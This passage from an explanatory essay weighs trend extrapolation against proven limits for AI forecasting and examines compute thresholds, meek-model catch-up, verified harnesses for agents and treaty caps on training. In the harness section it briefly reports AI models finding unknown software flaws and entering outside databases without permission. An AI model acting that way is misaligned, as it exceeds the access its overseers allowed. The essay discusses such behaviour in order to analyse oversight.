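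The larger uncertainty is whether results on such tasks carry over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and it is harder to use where nobody can quickly judge the answer.

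Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's trend, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, so the delay is getting longer.

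### Scaling laws that bend

A curve can also change slope. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. They cite Ethan Caballero and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed a formula for curves with bends in them. With one bend, it is

loss = E + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−kf)

Here x is the amount of computation or data, E is the irreducible loss, and b sets the height of the curve. The bend is at x = d, and f determines how gradual it is. The part of the loss above E falls as x^(−c) well before the bend and as x^(−(c+k)) well after it. If c is 0.1 and k is 0.2, ten times as much computation reduces that part by about 21% well before the bend and by about half well after it. If k is negative, progress slows after the bend instead. If the bend is sharp, measurements taken well before it contain almost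 no information about where it is or how steep the curve will be afterwards.

Kaplan's advice on dividing a training budget was an early case of a fitted law that failed at larger scales. In early 2025, progress from larger models also seemed to be slowing. Carlini noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and wondered whether developers would have to spend ten times as much for each small improvement. But developers had already begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and METR's time horizons grew faster than before.

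The returns from one method had fallen while the overall trend accelerated. Something similar happened in computing when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, which nobody could have made small enough to fit a million into a square inch. A limit on one method is therefore weak evidence about when the overall trend will end, unless there is reason to think that nobody will find another method.

### The record of predicted walls

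Carlini, a security researcher who wrote the essay a week before joining Anthropic, had made several wrong predictions about what language models could never do. Around 2021, Carlini believed that a system trained to predict the next word could not write more than a few coherent paragraphs or form an internal model of the world. Language models have since become far more capable than that.

By March 2025 Carlini had collected four other supposed limits and thought three of them were already partly wrong. People said models couldn't learn from a few examples, but OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles after seeing fewer than four. They said a model couldn't be better than its training data, but chess models trained on weak players' games could play better than any of those players. They also said models could reason for only a fixed number of steps, but chain-of-thought reasoning had disproved this.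 The fourth limit was that models couldn't produce new knowledge, and Carlini thought this might be the last barrier. The following year, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI produced the computer-checked proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Carlini explains these failures by comparing AI with attempts to reach the Moon. A taller tower or a better hot-air balloon gets closer to the Moon, but physical laws show that neither can reach it. Nobody knows of a similar law for language models, so critics have drawn lines based on what seemed plausible to them. Carlini suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should name a specific line in advance and agree to reconsider if a model crosses it.

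These failed predictions don't show that proven bounds are unreliable. Most were guesses not based on any theorem. The one about reasoning steps did resemble Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which still holds but doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning.

A series of failed predictions also doesn't show that there is no wall. Carlini still expects some fundamental obstacle to exponential progress, but doesn't know what it will be. Carlini's only evidence for it is that scaling any technology enormously tends to cause unexpected problems. Carlini is also unsure who has the burden of proof. Someone who claims that AI will surpass people at everything should have to give reasons. But if a trend has held while computation grew a millionfold, it also seems fair to ask a sceptic why it should fail over the next thousandfold increase.

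### Varshney's objection to extrapolation

Varshney thinks that forecasters rely too much on past data. Statistical methods can estimate the chance of a surprise, but not necessarily what the surprise would be. After 10,000 sunrises in a row, for example, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 10,002 chance that the sun will not rise the next day, but it does not predict what would happen instead.

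Varshney uses radio to illustrate the danger of thinking about a new technology in terms of an old one. People first called it wireless telegraphy, which suggested sending messages from one point to another. Its most important new ability was broadcasting to everyone, which a forecast based on telegraph traffic would have missed. Varshney would still use history, but as a source of ideas that strategists can combine in new ways. Limit theorems would then show which of the imagined futures are possible.

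The best reply is that nobody has the theorems Varshney wants, while trends exist and some have worked well. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolating Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, worked reasonably well. They also find that AI scaling laws have been surprisingly consistent over several orders of magnitude of computation. Forecasters can compare independent trends and have more confidence when the trends agree. Sarma and colleagues accept Varshney's central point that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

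Trends can also influence what they predict. The semiconductor industry used Moore's Law as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Moore's Law had no theorem behind it, but it gave engineers the kind of target that Varshney hopes a published limit would provide.

In practice, the usual alternative to a trend is expert opinion, which has a worse record. The RAND review covers four ways of forecasting when AI will match people: surveys of experts, prediction markets, extrapolation, and models that compare the growth of computation with an estimate of how much is needed. In 2022, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task, and a year later they gave 2047. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. An analysis of 95 earlier predictions found that experts' forecasts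 were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

Sarma and colleagues rate how consistent and independent the evidence from different sources is. They give a high rating to trends in computation and investment and to the general shift towards earlier forecast dates for human-level AI, a medium rating to scaling laws, and a low rating to predictions of a specific year. The ratings do not measure accuracy, because human-level AI has not arrived and nobody can yet score the forecasts.

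One of the review's shorter-term projections can soon be tested. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued, or in the late 2020s if progress returned to the older trend. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours, a working week, about two months after that measurement.

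Trends are the better guide for the next year or two, at least for tasks that a program can check. Forecasts based on trends have underestimated the speed of progress, but the known bounds are too loose to improve a forecast over so short a period. Beyond about ten years, small errors in the growth rate make an enormous difference to the forecast, and a bound on spending or energy can rule out forecasts that a trend alone would allow. Neither method can reliably predict a new kind of system.

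### Undoing a limit's assumptions

A very capable AI might make a bound irrelevant. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers whether a superintelligence could break limits that now seem absolute, such as Shannon's theorems or the halting problem. Lohn thinks this is unlikely and expects that such an AI would instead find unanticipated ways to invalidate the assumptions behind a limit.

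Guessing a random ten-character password drawn from the 95 characters on a standard keyboard takes about 3 × 10^19 attempts on average, or about a year at a trillion guesses a second. Greater intelligence wouldn't reduce the number of guesses, but an attacker who tricks the owner into typing the password on a fake website doesn't need to guess it. Similarly, engineers can prove that certain software is secure, but the proof holds only if the hardware works as intended. Lohn still considers such proofs useful because defenders can focus on protecting the assumptions, which is a smaller job than defending all of the software.

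The CMOS ceiling on chip efficiency has the same weakness. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, the 16 years in the earlier calculation would fall to eight. If AI designed a practical optical or reversible computer, the ceiling would no longer apply.

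## Which policy decisions can rest on a bound?

Governments have already set legal thresholds for training compute, but they based the numbers on trends and judgement because no theorem was available. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the first two rules. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report their security measures and safety test results. The next administration revoked the order. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

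The EU's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemically risky because of its abilities (Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models*).

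In the United States, the 10^26 figure remains in state law. California uses it to define a "frontier model", and the California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) includes which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make. A draft bill in Congress would override such laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but nobody has formally introduced it (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

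### Why 10^26 and not some other number?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its compute threshold over a higher or lower one. Thresholds rely on scaling laws, which relate compute to average loss rather than to specific abilities, and Hooker finds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

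A compute threshold could guarantee safety only if every model below it were harmless. Showing that would require a proven lower bound on the compute that dangerous abilities need, and nobody has one. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, cloud companies can check the figure, and a high threshold exempts small developers. Tests of a model's abilities are better evidence of risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to tests, and the results should determine which precautions the developer must take.

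This is a good argument for having a filter, but the filter can miss capable models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, while fine-tuning typically adds only about 1% to the total compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the US threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^27. They recommended counting only the main run, partly because later training used so little compute. That reason has weakened since developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

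A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it, although a model as weak as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. A threshold that included this computation would depend on how people use the model, which a regulator can't know in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets similar abilities with much less compute.

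In October 2025 the threshold of 10^26 operations covered only a few models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it would miss DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Later, compute thresholds could cover more models than regulators can examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

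Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that changes each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Using a percentage would keep the regulator's workload under control. But a rule that covered the top 5% would still apply to them if every model that year were harmless, and would leave out the other 95% even if all of them were dangerous. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether the rule would apply to them.

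*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation should mostly target what people do with AI. It compares compute thresholds to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, so seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Wang and colleagues would allow technical thresholds only when rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think the risk of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, can justify acting before any harm occurs.

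### If loss has a floor, do cheap models catch up?

Control through compute also assumes that models from large training runs stay well ahead of models from small ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they won't. A "meek" model is one trained on a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law for a developer who divides compute between model size and data in the best way:

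L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here L is the loss in nats per token, C is the training compute in operations, and 1.7 is the irreducible loss. Two developers each start by spending $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute each dollar buys by 3.9 every year. One developer keeps spending $1,000. The other, the leader, increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The table applies the formula to both developers.

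| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | Under 0.01 | 0.03 |

The gap in loss is widest after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget advantage keeps growing. The disputed value of the floor does not affect this result, because the same 1.7 appears in both losses and cancels out. The result requires only that loss cannot fall forever. The timing depends on the exponent, and with the smaller exponent from Kaplan's study the gap would peak after about ten years.

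Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of the two models predicts it better. By their formula, to be right 95% of the time, the judge needs about 13 tokens when the gap between them is widest and about 79 after 15 years.

But the same numbers can show the meek model falling behind. After ten years, its loss above the floor is about seven times the leader's. Under Barnett and Besiroglu's formula, an ideal judge would need about 17 tokens to tell the meek model's writing from a person's, and about 124 for the leader's. The meek model would also be nearly five years behind the leader, and this lag grows every year. A small difference in average loss can matter a great deal if it comes from the rare passages that require a difficult skill. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement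 learning, where a model can learn things that human text doesn't contain, or for contests in which each side looks for the other's weaknesses.

Their own evidence is mixed. On a standard test, the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run had nearly caught up with the best model at any price. But the gap between the best model of a fixed size and the best model of any size seemed to be constant or growing.

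### The gap between open and closed models

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a rough test. Most of their developers have far less compute than the leaders, though the models are not meek, because their developers spend millions and raise their budgets every year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. It probably can't by inventing better algorithms, since the leaders can run more experiments, or by copying, since the leaders can copy too. Distillation helps followers most, but Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. Open models had stayed behind the leaders by a roughly constant amount of time.

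The delay stayed roughly constant even as the gap in training compute grew. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer with a tenth as much should be a year behind. If distillation made up for a factor of three of that gap, the delay would fall to about six months. Followers can therefore make up part of their disadvantage, but a steady delay is not the convergence that the meek-model argument predicts.

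The policy conclusion still holds, because it depends only on falling costs. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. If better chips and algorithms cut the cost of reproducing it 4.5-fold a year, it will cost about $54,000 after five years, however capable the leading models are by then. A limit on compute can delay the spread of such an ability, and Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only large organisations have it a "governance window". They say governments would need far more monitoring or controls on data, algorithms and research to keep the ability rare after that.

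### Measuring rivals on an absolute scale

Besides improving thresholds, one use Varshney proposes for theorems is judging a rival country's technology. Analysts can compare armed forces by counting missiles, but private companies build much of America's emerging technology, and Varshney notes that the intelligence agencies can't collect information on those companies directly. A fundamental limit would give analysts a fixed point of comparison.

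Judging a rival's system by its distance from a theoretical limit would work for a radio link. If a rival's error-correcting code needed 1% more power than Shannon's minimum, an analyst would know that nobody could do much better. With language models, the answer depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model has a loss of 1.95 nats per token and a foreign one has a loss of 2.00 on the same text. If the floor is 1.69, the foreign model is 19% further from it than the American model. If the floor is 1.89, the foreign model is 83% further away. Published fits to the same experiments include both values for the floor.

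Chips have a better ceiling, but it adds little when comparing countries. The best chips reach about 1.4% of the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit. A rival's chip at 0.7% would be half as efficient, but an analyst could learn that by measuring both chips. The ceiling shows only that both countries still have a lot of room to improve. For now, it is more useful to compare how much countries spend on compute and how many months one trails the other on the same tests.

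### Paying for more than one route

Varshney also worked with RAND on a report arguing that training ever larger models is not the only path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the United States should not rely on it alone. Varshney particularly favours algebraic methods such as information lattice learning, which came close to human accuracy on one image-classification task where vision transformers did poorly.

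The conjecture that plain transformers can't become generally intelligent is weak support for a forecast, but it can be enough to justify funding an alternative as a hedge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the main approach stalls, and a 20% chance that an alternative would then succeed if a government had funded it early. The funding therefore has a 2% chance of paying off. If success would be worth $1 trillion, the government could reasonably spend up to $20 billion, which is the most it would lose if the conjecture is false.

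If a new method funded as a hedge reached the same abilities with much less compute, rules based on training compute would no longer work, so a government that funds such research should not count on those rules to last. Varshney helped develop information lattice learning, which is a reason to have other people choose which approaches get funded.

### A certificate that does not depend on the model

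Varshney's final proposal is to require formal verification certificates for AI systems before people use them. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system always obeys a stated rule. The government would set the requirement and leave the method open, much as Britain's Longitude Prize let a clockmaker win where people might have expected an astronomer. A company could try to verify the neural network itself, which nobody can yet do at scale, or use a more transparent kind of system. It could also put a verified program, or *harness*, between the model and the outside world.

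A harness for an agent that pays a company's bills might allow payments only to approved accounts and only up to $10,000 a day. Engineers could prove that the harness blocks all other payments, whatever the model outputs. The company could then lose at most $300,000 through these payments in 30 days, even with a more intelligent model. Engineers choose this limit, so they can make it as strict as they like, unlike the limits on engines that physicists discovered. Nuclear engineers follow the same principle when they build fail-safes that don't depend on the reactor working normally.

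The proof behind a harness covers only the rule that someone wrote down, so Varshney's claim that a harness can handle any unseen capability is too strong. The proof can't show that an approved supplier's bill is honest, and if the agent may also send email, it can't limit what a persuasive message leads a reader to do. It also assumes that the hardware works and that no other route to the bank exists. Those assumptions need testing, because AI models have already found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, as Ziosi and colleagues note. A certificate is most valuable where a simple rule covers the harm, as with payments or access to files. Officials could require one for such uses now, but nobody knows what rule to prove for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

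### Which errors matter

A loose upper bound can't show that a system is safe, because the system could do great harm while performing far below it. When a regulator is judging safety, an error is dangerous only if it underestimates the system's ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly advises against using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

The same loose ceiling can be good enough to reject a claim. Suppose inspectors suspect a country of hiding a 1-megawatt data centre. With today's best chips, it could perform at most about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. With chips 1,000 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues gave for conventional designs, it could perform about 10^28. A report that the site had completed a run of 10^30 operations in that time would almost certainly be false, unless the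 site used some other kind of computer.

Planners can use the ceiling in the same way to size a power grid. A run of 10^30 operations over 100 days would take about 29 gigawatts with today's best chips and 0.4 gigawatts at the central CMOS estimate. The range is wide, but planners can infer from it that better conventional chips probably won't eliminate the demand. A wrong estimate could lead to some unused power lines or a delayed project, and planners can revise it as new chips come out.

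Officials need upper bounds on a particular model's capabilities, found by testing, to decide whether it is safe. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, thresholds based on what a model can do, along with estimates of risk, can help with such decisions. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it failed every test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

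Such tests can set a much tighter ceiling than any theorem, and they measure the dangerous ability itself. But a test proves only that a model can do at least what it did in the test. To conclude that it can do no more, testers have to assume that they got close to its best performance. The result also goes out of date quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by nearly 80% in three months, so a judgement about one model is weak evidence about the next. A government that relies on models being too limited to be dangerous has to test every new model and plan what to do when one shows the dangerous ability.

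### A checklist applied to a cap on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes worldwide compute thresholds to pause AI development. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than, say, 10^26 operations, to stop anyone from building an AI that could do research as well as a human scientist.

| Question | Answer for this cap |
|---|---|
| Which resource does it limit? | Operations in one training run. Inspectors can estimate these from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. It leaves out the computation used to answer questions. |
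| What has to be true? | No method can reach human-level research with less than 10^26 operations. Nobody has proved this, and a human brain does only about 10^24 in its first 32 years, although evolution had already designed it. |
| How far is it from current systems? | A few models had already passed 10^26 by October 2025, so the cap would affect the largest developers at once. |
| What would void it? | Better algorithms, distillation from models that already exist, more computation per answer, or secret training runs. |

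Under the second answer, the cap can't serve as a guarantee. Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate of 10^35 operations and Cotra's of 10^41 don't help, because they are amounts that may be enough, not amounts that are necessary.

The cap could still slow the growth of effective compute. Without it, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes two years. The cap would block gains from spending and hardware, so only better algorithms would raise the effective compute of the largest permitted run. If they raised it threefold a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 4.2 years. It might take longer, because some of the largest past gains from better algorithms appeared only at large scale. To stop the growth, the treaty would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year, and in less than five years it would forbid a training run the size of Chinchilla's.

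Enforcement would also get harder. With today's best chips, a run of 10^26 operations over 100 days needs at least 3 megawatts, about as much as 2,400 American homes use. A lower cap or better chips would reduce that. Inspectors who looked only for large power stations would miss such a run, so the treaty would have to track the chips.
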